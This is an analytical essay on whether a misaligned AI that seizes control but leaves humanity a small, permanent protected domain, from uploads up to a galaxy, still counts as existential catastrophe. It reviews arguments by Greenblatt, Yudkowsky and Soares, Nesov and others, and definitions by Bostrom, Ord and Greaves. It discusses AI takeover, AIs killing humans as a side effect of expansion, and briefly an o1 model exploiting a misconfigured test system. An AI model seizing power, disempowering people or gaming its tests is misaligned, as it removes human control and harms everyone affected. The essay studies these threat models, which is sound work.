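# Whether humanity keeping a small share of cosmic resources still counts as existential catastrophe

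## What outcome is in question, and how small is the share?

In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems gain effectively all the power that Earth-originating civilisation holds. An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers and humanity intend. A takeover could end in human extinction, but it doesn't have to. Suppose the AI goes on to control every galaxy within reach but leaves humans the solar system. It keeps the Sun and the planets safe for them, lets them live as they like, and never takes any of it back. These people and their descendants are healthy and, by any present standard, rich for as long as the solar system can support life, but they never get anything beyond it.

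The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the term "existential catastrophe" to both the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The solar-system case does not meet the first condition, because humans survive, and so does the AI, which also came from Earth. The second condition is harder to apply. Nobody has to die, and people can go on learning and building for longer than civilisation has so far existed, but almost everything that humanity might have settled or used has gone to something else. Bostrom does not put a number on "drastic". A loss threshold, written α, would specify the fraction of value that an event must destroy to count as an existential catastrophe. This loss must be measured against a baseline, either the best attainable future or the one that people could expect before the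 event.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, point out that an existential catastrophe need not involve human extinction. In one of their examples, a misaligned superintelligent AI disempowers humanity, creates a future of near-zero value and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved giant pandas. They count this as an existential catastrophe, which is an easy verdict because the example stipulates the near-zero value. The solar-system case stipulates only that the inhabitants live well and that their domain is small. People disagree about whether a small domain alone could bring the value of the future close to zero.

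In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov thinks present AI development will probably leave humanity alive but with only a "tiny sliver" of the resources it could have had, and a quality of life as good as those modest resources allow. Nesov still considers this a serious loss. A given amount of matter can support only so much computation, so people confined to one star could never grow into minds on the scale of the AIs in charge. Having fewer resources would also reduce how long their civilisation could last in the very distant future, when stars have burnt out and usable energy is scarce everywhere.

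### Five sizes of domain

The protected domain is the region or quantity of resources that the AI leaves to humans and does not take back. It could be much smaller or much larger than the solar system, and five sizes will serve as test cases.

In the smallest case, humans live on as uploads, minds that run as software on a modest amount of computing hardware. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that the connections of one human brain amount to about 100 terabytes, and that a gram of diamond, with two carbon isotopes serving as ones and zeros, could store the minds of the whole population of Britain. At that density, everyone now alive would fit into roughly 130 grams. Running the minds also takes power, and we can generously assume that the hardware gets as much as humanity uses today.

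People have long doubted whether an upload is the same person as the original. One reader of Nesov's essay compared such a reconstruction to a twin brother. To study the size of the share separately, we assume that people do survive the transfer. The discussion under the essay also includes a less generous proposal, in which the AI lets the present population die and later restarts humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Those deaths put the proposal outside the scenario.

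The second size is Earth with the sunlight that falls on it, while the AI takes the rest of the Sun's output. This arrangement is odd but makes physical sense. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, made from the planet Mercury, which self-expanding machinery could take apart in about 31 years. The AI would only have to leave Earth's light unblocked. The third size is the opening case, the Sun's whole output, which is far more to grant than Earth. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay on what advanced AI would want with the Sun, notes that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years, which makes it the obvious nearby source of material for computers.

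The last two outcomes on the list are keeping one galaxy and keeping one per cent of all cosmic resources. Both are enormous by the standards of ordinary human ambition. They are included because, on some views, keeping only the solar system would be an existential catastrophe but keeping some larger share might not be.

The AI uses whatever it keeps for its own purposes. Those uses might be good or terrible, but we assume they are neither, except when discussing a view that makes their value the issue.

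All five arrangements are permanent by stipulation. This matters because humanity would lose little territory if the AI held it back for a million years and then handed over the rest of the universe intact. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a delay of that length would make only about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies now within reach unreachable. A billion-year delay would make about 20 per cent unreachable. Institutions enforced by digital agents might never change. MacAskill and Assadi argue that such agents, unlike human officials, can make exact copies of themselves, keep backups in many places and reload old versions to check that their goals have not drifted.

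### How much lies within reach

The accessible universe is the part of the universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach, given the speed of light and cosmic expansion. It is finite, even if the universe as a whole is infinite. Its matter and energy are the cosmic resources that humans would keep a share of.

The reason is that the space between groups of galaxies is stretching, and at an accelerating rate. Light that leaves Earth today has to cross gaps that widen as it travels. Cosmologists often measure in comoving distance, which divides out the expansion, so that a remote galaxy keeps roughly the same distance for all time. On this scale light covers less and less ground each year, and the total converges on a limit. Ord writes the distance that a signal sent at time *t* can ever cover as

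rₐ(t) = D − d(t),

where D is the furthest that light from the Big Bang can ever get and d(t) is how far it has got by time *t*. D is 62.9 billion light years. In the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang, light has covered 46.4 billion of them, which leaves 16.5 billion for anything setting out now. Over 95 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe lie beyond that distance. The sphere is also shrinking, by about three galaxies a year, and in roughly 150 billion years it will contain only the Local Group, the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies that gravity holds together with it.

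Ord notes that these figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit on the number of reachable galaxies, and any fixed domain would shrink towards zero as a share of the total. Even then, the decay of matter or encounters with other civilisations could limit how much anyone could use. Other civilisations could also claim part of the universe that is accessible under the standard model, but the shares below don't account for them.

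Ord estimates that the sphere contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, based on a density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic region a million light years on a side, and rounds up to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about 4 billion are within reach. Two differences explain most of the gap. First, Armstrong and Sandberg count only "bright" galaxies, which gives them less than half of Ord's density. Second, Ord's sphere is the limit for light, whereas their fastest probe leaves at 99 per cent of light speed and then coasts, losing speed relative to the galaxies around it as space expands. It gets about 13 billion light years out, and a sphere of that radius has about half the volume of Ord's. They calculate that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach only 116 million galaxies.

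Ord gives a range of 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, and MacAskill and Assadi put the number of accessible star systems at roughly 10²². As a check, if each galaxy has as many stars as the Milky Way, 2.5 × 10¹¹ by Armstrong and Sandberg's figure, then 4 billion galaxies would contain 10²¹ stars and 20 billion would contain 5 × 10²¹. This report uses a total of 10²² star systems from here on, though that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Travel speed matters more, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of distance. A civilisation whose ships kept up only a tenth of light speed would reach a thousandth as many star systems. One star system would then be one part in 10¹⁹ of the total, which is still a tiny share.

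### The retained fraction

The retained fraction, *f*, is the protected domain's share of all cosmic resources. For a domain of *n* star systems, *f* is *n* divided by 10²². For anything smaller than a star system, *f* can be calculated as the power that humans keep divided by the Sun's output, then divided by 10²². This calculation requires three energy figures.

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. NASA's *Basic Facts about the Sun* gives 3.83 × 10³³ ergs per second, or 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant* gives 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of this, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts; the Bureau's figure is 1.75 × 10¹⁷, and Ord rounds to 2 × 10¹⁷. Humanity now uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's total energy supply in 2025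 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), which averages 1.9 × 10¹³ watts over the year. That is more than 50% higher than the 12 trillion watts given in Ord's paper.

| Variant | What humans keep | Retained fraction *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads on a little hardware | 2 × 10¹³ watts | 5 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| Earth with its sunlight | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts | 4.5 × 10⁻³² |
| The whole output of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, one star system | 10⁻²² |
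| One galaxy | 2.5 × 10¹¹ star systems | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One per cent of everything | 10²⁰ star systems | 10⁻² |

The rows differ by large and uneven factors. Earth's sunlight is about 8,500 times the uploads' budget, the Sun's whole output is more than two billion times Earth's sunlight, and a galaxy is 250 billion Suns. Even if humanity kept a whole galaxy, its share would be one part in forty billion.

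Counting star systems is a crude way to measure resources because it treats them all as equal, and the Sun is brighter than most stars. Ord puts the combined starlight of the accessible universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. The Sun's share of that is 10⁻²⁰ and the Milky Way's is 10⁻⁹, which are respectively 100 and 40 times their shares in the table. The Sun has 333,000 times Earth's mass, so by mass Earth is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ of the total, several thousand times its share by sunlight. Mass may well be the better measure for an advanced civilisation. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, according to Ord, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. By any of these measures, a single galaxy, let alone the Sun, still has far less than one per cent of the total.

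How much these numbers matter depends on what makes a future good or bad. On the total view, an outcome is better the larger its sum of wellbeing, whoever has it, so a tiny *f* looks ruinous if wellbeing grows in proportion to resources. On a bounded view, an outcome's value also rises with total wellbeing but approaches a ceiling, and a single flourishing solar system might already be close to it.

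On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for some particular person. The trillions who would have lived around other stars never exist, so on the simplest version of the view the outcome is not worse for them, and whether it is worse depends on how the people in the protected domain fare.

The self-determination view holds that it matters whether humanity governs itself, apart from how well people live. A related worry is domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. People in the solar system would be dominated in this sense however kindly the AI behaved, and they still would be if they held a whole galaxy only by the AI's permission.

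## Why would an AI in control leave humans anything?

After a takeover, humans could not defend a protected domain or win one back, so they would have one only if the AI wanted them to or someone else gave it an incentive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think both are unlikely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if any group builds a superintelligent AI with methods like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, gives two main reasons: humans are almost never the most efficient means to an end, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. Other people who worry about takeover think the AI would probably let some humans live, because doing so would take almost none of its resources.

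### The argument for zero

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) argues that a superintelligence would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so large, as people sometimes suggest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) republished the piece from Twitter. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sunlight by leaving a hole for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this loss to $77, which is the same fraction of the $170 billion he estimates the French billionaire Bernard Arnault has. Arnault wouldn't notice losing $77, but he still doesn't give it to whoever asks.

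Yudkowsky uses this comparison only to argue that Arnault's decision to spend $77 on something depends on whether he wants it, which has very little to do with his wealth. Arnault may well give money away, and he could buy a $77 biscuit if he wanted one. But he would be unlikely to fund a given cause by accident. He could make a little over two billion random $77 purchases before his fortune ran out, and there are far more than two billion things to buy.

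A human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping all 8 billion people alive would take about 800 gigawatts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive even in a far smaller solar system than ours.

The argument needs at least one AI that keeps wanting more energy. Yudkowsky expects this because companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training for hard problems rewards persistence. If a company's AI ran off to live quietly on one solar panel, the company would count that as a failure and build another. His example of persistence is o1, an OpenAI model that faced a computer-security test whose target had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to start the target and had the target print the answer. This shows persistence within one task, which falls some way short of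 wanting a whole star's energy, so the argument depends mostly on his other point, about preferences. Training might leave an AI with a hundred strange preferences, and the AI would keep wanting more energy if a little more could always help satisfy just one of them.

Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. Earth would freeze once solar collectors had enclosed the Sun, and heavy industry on the ground might make the planet uninhabitable sooner. Soares has also argued that people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival to it, which would give the first a reason to get rid of them. This reason seems weaker for an AI in full control, since guarding a small population would also take almost none of its resources.

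Perhaps humans could trade with the AI for sunlight. People who hope so usually cite Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, by which two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia spends 26 hours and Sylvania spends 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, each country gets the same food, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

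The law of comparative advantage compares trading with leaving each other alone, but a much stronger party can also take what the other has. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of labour. If it could seize the land that feeds Sylvania's workers and settle its own people there, it would gain 45 hours of more productive labour. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but many no longer earned enough to cover the cost of their hay. Similarly, humans could keep their sunlight through trade only if they used it to make something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could do this.

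### The argument from low cost

Ryan Greenblatt agrees that an AI with no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing them. But in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he argues that a very small motive could be enough to prevent this, and that AIs may well have one.

In Greenblatt's account, an AI that spared people would mainly lose time. Expanding as fast as possible might involve boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for energy, so the AI would have to hold back while it built shelters and moved people in. Greenblatt thinks this would slow it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Galaxies would keep slipping out of reach during the delay, but he puts the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI will ever have. Ord's figure for a million-year delay is consistent with this. Scaled down, it implies a loss of about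 two parts in ten billion for a year's delay and less than two parts in a hundred billion for a month's. Preserving Earth would take more resources than sheltering its people, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth.

An AI might leave humans something because of its own preferences or as part of a trade with other civilisations. Aliens it met later might reward it for having kept humans alive. It might also spare humans in the hope that civilisations it can never contact will do something it values in return, which is called acausal trade. Either way, someone has to care enough about human survival to give up resources for it. In the discussion under his essay, Greenblatt gave trade somewhat more weight than the AI's own concern, about 60 to 40.

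Nesov puts more weight on the AI's own concern for humans. He thinks humans probably wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took trivial resources and carried no risk. Training on human writing, or partly successful attempts at alignment, might give AIs the same modest goodwill towards us. For that goodwill to last, the AIs would have to keep their own values, and those of their successors, from drifting.

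Nesov also gives a reason to expect the survivors to live well. Farm animals suffer as a by-product of people using them. A mature superintelligence would need nothing from humans, so it would have no such reason to treat them badly. Once it had set aside some matter for them, its technology could use that matter extremely well with few additional resources. The matter itself would remain valuable to the AI, because in the long run its only constraints are the amount of matter and the limits on reaching it.

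### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt gives numerical estimates for all of this, but they are all guesses. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

He starts with an 85 per cent chance that an AI that has taken over has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would fail to save them from the AI's industrial expansion. Together these give about a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that the motive exists and suffices. He also sees a 30 per cent chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. A motive that strong would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20 to 15 per cent. The AI might also not want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, he puts the chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity at 25 per cent, which includes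 a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

The AI might also kill people to win or keep power, and Greenblatt adds a 5 per cent chance of extinction for this. He adds another 4 per cent for an AI that actively wants people dead, or wants to change them so drastically that he would count them as dead. This brings the total chance of extinction, given a takeover, to roughly 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so on average about half of the people now alive would die.

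This result depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure. One reader found the reasoning sensible but put the chance of the AI caring "even a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader gave about 1 per cent to preferences left over from training, because they thought an alignment effort good enough to instil real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover. They gave another 1 per cent to trade with humans elsewhere who had kept control of their AI, and 5 to 10 per cent to trade with aliens. Replacing the 85 per cent with the reader's figure lowers the chance that a small motive exists and suffices from about 70 per cent to about 10.

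Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct only if everyone dies within 300 years of the takeover and because of it, and he counts people who willingly become uploads as alive. His 75 per cent estimate therefore covers outcomes in which people live in shelters on a ruined Earth, or keep a protected domain for a few centuries and then lose it, so it doesn't measure how likely any of the permanent arrangements in the table above are.

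Some forecasts don't separate death from disempowerment. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book, estimated a 2.6 per cent chance that misaligned AI kills everyone or leaves them radically disempowered. He multiplied the chances of passing five stages: people build such an AI, ordinary training fails to align it, better methods fail too, no near miss leads to a shutdown, and the AI is able to overpower humanity. Max Harms of MIRI, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026), objects that the list leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people gradually losing power. The five stages also don't cover whether an AI that overpowered humanity would let anyone live, so the estimate doesn't show how likely humans would be to survive or how large a share they would keep.

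### Would slight concern be enough?

An AI could prefer that humans live and still leave them nothing. Another of Greenblatt's readers pointed out that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents would buy only peaches, rather than spend one per cent of their fruit money on apples. A billionth of the accessible universe is at least twenty galaxies, and an AI choosing between those and Earth might take the galaxies.

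The sceptical reader who gave 10 to 15 per cent also sketched a scoring rule meant to describe an AI that would slow its expansion to avoid killing anyone. The AI loses one point for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would therefore lose it as many points as it would gain from eight million stars. But a year's delay loses about 2 × 10¹² of the 10²² star systems within reach, so this AI would be willing to wait only a couple of minutes. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person at about twenty stars.

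Greenblatt replied that he counts a motive only if the AI would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for it. He thinks this kind of concern is fairly natural, since most people would not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to spare the people using some of it. The disagreement is largely about whether AIs will give special weight to beings who already exist, as humans often do. Humans are the only example anyone has, and they are a poor guide to minds produced by a different process.

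Even an AI that would normally accept a small loss for humans' sake might be too impatient to do so. If it discounts the future steeply enough, it could lose more than a millionth of what it values from a month's delay, thousands of times what a patient AI would lose. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less tempting, because much of what the AI stood to gain would have lost its value by the time it had won. An impatient AI would be more willing to make a deal with humans instead.

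Competition looks like a more serious problem. Suppose several AIs are racing to claim resources and can't agree to slow down together. If they all waited a month, they would lose only a tiny fraction of the total, but an AI that waited alone might lose much of its own share to the others. An AI might also never act on a very slight concern for humans. Human organisations are bad at small, cheap tasks unrelated to their main business, though Greenblatt doubts that an AI running a huge industrial expansion would have the same trouble.

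Yudkowsky and Soares have a different objection, about the kind of life people would get. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of the book's supplement, they suppose an AI does spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". They expect its other preferences to interfere. An AI that wanted to conserve humans might edit them, just as people who want to conserve nature might still remove parasites that eat animals alive. It might grant any wish that fits within an energy budget, including somebody's wish for humanity to end. Or it might put digitised people into a simulation and leave them alone, until the first to master the system becomes a permanent dictator.

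They offer these as illustrations and don't predict any of them. Greenblatt replied, again in the discussion of his essay, that respecting what existing people actually want is a fairly natural form of concern and needn't take many more resources than a cruder one. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, though, the five test cases are unusually lucky outcomes, because in all of them people live well and as they choose. Even in the lucky case, they write in their supplement, confining humanity to a "terrarium" when it could have filled the stars would be a "cosmic-scale tragedy".

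### What the AI pays and what humans receive

The main reason to expect humans to survive is that the AI would give up little by sparing them. A motive just strong enough for that small sacrifice would not lead the AI to make the much larger one of giving up a large share of the universe. However, the amount the AI sacrifices can differ enormously from the share humans receive.

Suppose the AI gives up a billionth of its resources, or 10¹³ star systems, so that people can stay on Earth. Almost all of this loss consists of galaxies that drift out of reach while the AI's expansion is delayed, and nobody receives them. Humans keep one planet and its sunlight, which is 4.5 × 10⁻³² of the total resources, so the AI gives up about 10²² times as much as humans gain.

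Once the AI has accepted the delay, giving humans a larger domain takes little more from it. The Sun's whole output is 10⁻²² of the total, roughly a hundred billion times less than the AI loses by waiting a month. Greenblatt told a reader much the same: for a patient AI with no special wish for nearby resources, the loss from giving humans a star in the long run is negligible beside the loss from the initial delay. Saving resources therefore gives the AI hardly any reason to keep humans to Earth when they could have the Sun. Even a galaxy, at 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total, is about what the AI loses in six weeks of delay. One per cent of everything is far more, ten million times the billionth that Greenblatt treats as an upper limit on what the AI gives up by letting humans survive.

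An AI willing to give humans a galaxy might still not do it, because keeping them alive could take far less. Someone who would pay $1,000 to save a sick cat pays $50 if that is what the vet charges. Greenblatt's 30 per cent for a large motive likewise concerns how much an AI would be willing to give, which may be more than it does give. A thousandth of all resources is 10¹⁹ star systems, but an AI that wanted only to keep humans alive would give them what they needed to survive and keep the rest. In the full version of the scoring rule above, a star in human hands is worth 10 points to the AI and a star in its own hands 1,000, so it never gives away a star that human survival doesn't require. Humans would get a large share only from an AI that also valued their having resources.

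A commenter on Nesov's essay argues that a small share is a fragile outcome, because humans would die out if the AI valued them a little less and gain real power if it valued them a little more. But the range between those outcomes may be wide. If keeping humans alive takes a billionth of the AI's resources and sharing power with them takes at least one per cent, the AI's concern for humans could vary ten-million-fold and still leave them with only a small share. Nobody knows how likely an AI's concern is to fall within that range, or whether it would have any.

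## How much must be lost for it to count as existential?

An AI that spares humans out of slight concern for them will probably leave them a very small share of the universe. Whether that is an existential catastrophe depends partly on how much value an event must destroy to qualify. Neither Bostrom's definition nor the other well-known ones give a number.

### Definitions without a number

Aird (2020) traces the change in wording in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. In 2002 Bostrom wrote of outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. About ten years later he used "destruction" instead. "Destruction" sounds more severe, since potential can be curtailed without being destroyed, but neither word specifies how much of it must be lost.

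In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom also sorts existential catastrophes into four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The solar-system case is closest to flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches technological maturity, roughly the point at which it has all the important technology that is possible, but achieves only a small fraction of the value it could have achieved. People confined to the solar system could also reach technological maturity, so whether theirs is a flawed realisation depends on whether they would achieve more than a small fraction of that value. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, which might include the AI. If it does, any good the AI did with the rest of the universe would count too. The five test cases avoid this complication by assuming that what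 the AI does with the rest of the universe is neither good nor bad.

"A small fraction" is more informative than "drastic". Nobody would call 70 per cent a small fraction, but one reader might accept 30 per cent as small and another only 1 per cent.

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord includes both complete destruction, as in extinction, and nearly complete destruction, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation that leaves room for some very minor flourishing. He leaves the thresholds vague on purpose, but an event qualifies only if "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". These two conditions suggest different thresholds. Someone who has lost 60 per cent of their savings has lost the greater part of them, but the 40 per cent they still have is more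 than "very little".

Ord also chose not to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. That potential could be the value of the best future still open, or an average over the futures that might happen. His definition therefore doesn't specify what fraction of the potential must be lost or how to measure the potential itself.

Aird worries that readers will take "destruction" to mean complete destruction, so he would speak of destroying "the vast majority" of humanity's long-term potential. He calls smaller permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes", and adds that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant. Under this wording, a loss of, say, 30 per cent would not be existential, but Aird doesn't specify how large a loss would have to be.

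### Greaves's formula

The Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, replaces the vague word with a variable. Her definition compares an event with human extinction. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V | C) > α × [E(V) − E(V | X)].

V is the value of the future. E(V) is its expected value before the event, which is the average across all the ways the future might go, weighted by how probable each is on the available evidence. E(V | C) is the same average given that C happens. X is immediate, painless human extinction, and α, the loss threshold, is a large fraction below one. C counts as existential if it lowers the expected value of the future by more than α times as much as X would.

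The formula uses extinction as the fixed point for measuring what fraction of a future's value is lost. Without a fixed point, it would mean little to call one future 10 per cent as good as another, because nobody knows where zero lies on a scale of value for whole futures. Measuring from extinction also leaves out value that has nothing to do with humanity, such as the pleasures of aliens whom humans never meet, because that value is the same whether or not humans die out. The benchmark works only if extinction would be enormously bad, which is false on some person-affecting views.

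Greaves discusses the size of α only in a footnote, where she writes that it might be 90 per cent, "but 50% would also be reasonable". She thinks a vague threshold is a merit, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. But if humans keep a fifth of the future's expected value, the 80 per cent loss counts as an existential catastrophe at α = 0.5 and not at α = 0.9.

She also prefers a version of the formula that considers only what C would cause, not what C would be evidence of. In her example, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and advanced AI secretly makes its rule permanent. People go on hoping to overthrow it. If they later found out the truth, their estimate of the future's value would collapse, so the formula as written would count the discovery as an existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover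 and that the discovery only revealed it. Similarly, if an AI took the universe and humans learned a century later that it would never give any of it back, the catastrophe would be the takeover, not the discovery.

Unlike Bostrom's definition, her formula does not require a loss to be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which everything returns to normal. With enough victims, the fall in expected value could match that of extinction, even though the damage would be over by 2200. Requiring permanence would exclude such cases. All five protected domains would meet that requirement, since the AI never gives anything back.

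### Five per cent, or nearly everything?

Some people would set α far below 50 per cent. In a 2021 survey about AI risk, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked researchers how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how much less he meant, and whether a future 99.9 per cent as good as possible would count.

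Bensinger said that losing 0.1 per cent of the future would be very bad but wouldn't quite count as an existential catastrophe. Losing one galaxy wouldn't count either, because it is such a small portion of what is within reach, but losing a tenth of all reachable galaxies would be a clear existential catastrophe. He was willing to call a future with 90 per cent of the possible value both a win, because humanity would have survived several large dangers, and an existential catastrophe.

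Aird disagreed. He thought "drastically curtail" more naturally meant reducing something to much less than half, though he admitted that Ord's wording might have influenced him. He would have called a 10 per cent loss a non-existential trajectory change. Bensinger then reread Bostrom's four classes and found that they supported Aird's reading. The classes are supposed to cover every existential catastrophe, and one of them, flawed realisation, leaves only a small fraction of the attainable value. If losing a tenth counted as existential, a mature civilisation that achieved 90 per cent of the attainable value would be an existential catastrophe that fits none of the four classes.

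Bensinger still thought his wider definition was more useful. He suggested that he might need a new term, "hyperastronomical catastrophe", for anything that reduced the total value of the future by 5 per cent or more. Aird thought a new term was unnecessary because people could say "trajectory change" and state roughly how large the loss was. He also thought that if losses between 5 and 90 per cent had a special name, people would want names for all the other ranges.

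Bensinger's main argument was that no important threshold lies between losing 40 per cent of the future's value and losing 90 per cent. He had more often wanted to distinguish a 40 per cent loss from a 0.4 per cent loss. He could see a reason to separate 40 from 90 per cent when counting deaths, because a disaster that killed 90 per cent of people would be much more likely to end in extinction or permanent collapse. He could also imagine two reasons to focus on losses of value above 90 per cent. Very few events might cause medium-sized losses, in which case a narrow term would help people appreciate how bad the events it covers are. The word "existential" also suggests something about as bad as ceasing to exist.

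Aird has the better reading of Bostrom and Ord, as Bensinger largely accepted. But Bensinger is right that a threshold of 90 per cent loss doesn't mark any natural boundary. A drop from 11 to 9 per cent in the share of the future's value that humans keep is no worse than a drop from 61 to 59, but only the first crosses the threshold. Any exact value of α is a convention, and people can adopt different conventions while agreeing about how bad every outcome is.

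The exact threshold also matters less when the losses are extreme. If a failure with advanced AI almost always means losing more than 98 per cent of the future's value, it makes little difference whether the threshold is 50 or 80 per cent. Bensinger said he left his survey question vague partly for this reason.

### Loss compared with what?

The meaning of a 90 per cent threshold depends on what the 90 per cent is measured against. None of the definitions above compares the future with the present, a standard by which a rich and healthy population with the whole Sun to itself would look like a great success. Ord writes that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its current state, something that only locked in the current state would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the choice may have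 fixed a terrible outcome for the rest of its life.

People easily confuse the two comparisons. One respondent to Bensinger's survey complained that "drastically less than it could have been" might describe either a destroyed world or a future far better than the present that still fell drastically short of what was possible. The respondent gave a compromise answer and said it would have been lower if the question had covered only the destroyed world.

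That leaves two baselines, the best attainable future and the future that people could expect before the event. The same outcome can count as an existential catastrophe against one baseline but not the other. Suppose that an AI takes over and leaves humans 5 per cent of all cosmic resources, which they use perfectly, while the other 95 per cent produces nothing of value. Suppose also that value is proportional to resources, with extinction worth 0 and the best attainable future worth 100. This outcome is then worth 5.

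Compared with the best attainable future, humanity has lost 95 of 100 points. This loss counts as an existential catastrophe at both α = 0.5 and α = 0.9.

But perhaps the prospects were already poor. Suppose that before the takeover there was a one in five chance of the best future and a four in five chance of a worthless one, giving an expected value of 20. The takeover lowers this to 5, a loss of 15, which is 75 per cent of what would be lost through extinction. That is more than the 10 points required at α = 0.5 but less than the 18 required at α = 0.9. At the higher threshold, whether the same takeover counts as an existential catastrophe therefore depends on the baseline.

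Let *b* be the value of the baseline as a fraction of the best attainable future, so *b* is 1 in the first comparison and 0.2 in the second. Let *f* be the fraction of resources humans retain. If they use their share perfectly, the fraction of value lost is 1 − *f*/*b*. The outcome is an existential catastrophe when this loss exceeds α, which happens when *f* is less than (1 − α) × *b*.

| Loss threshold α | Share below which the outcome counts, against the best attainable future | Share below which it counts, against an expected future worth 20% of the best |
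|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2% |

With Bensinger's threshold of a 5 per cent loss and the best future as the baseline, humans would have to keep at least 95 per cent of everything to avoid an existential catastrophe. With Greaves's 90 per cent threshold and the more pessimistic baseline, keeping 2 per cent would be enough.

Greaves rejects defining "potential" as the value of the best future that remains possible, although this seems to fit how Bostrom and Ord use the term. First, almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity exactly, so potential in this sense might never fall. Second, suppose a dictatorship that looks permanent has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before, but Greaves thinks the takeover should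 still count as an existential catastrophe, because a very good future has gone from likely to very unlikely.

Greaves also considers a definition, mentioned by Ord, that equates potential with the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. But many existential catastrophes are bad because nobody expects humanity to act well in them. A global dictatorship would be much less worrying if we could assume that everyone, including the dictators, would do what was best. She concludes that a sensible definition of potential amounts to expected value.

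Her objections have less force against the protected domains, which are permanent by stipulation. The best future still open to people in the solar system has shrunk to what one star can support, however well they behave. In real life, nobody could be certain that this limit was permanent. Someone who saw a one-in-a-million chance that the AI would eventually hand over everything would have to value that chance at 10¹⁶ star systems, far more than the one humans held. This would still be only a millionth of the best future, so the verdict would stay the same.

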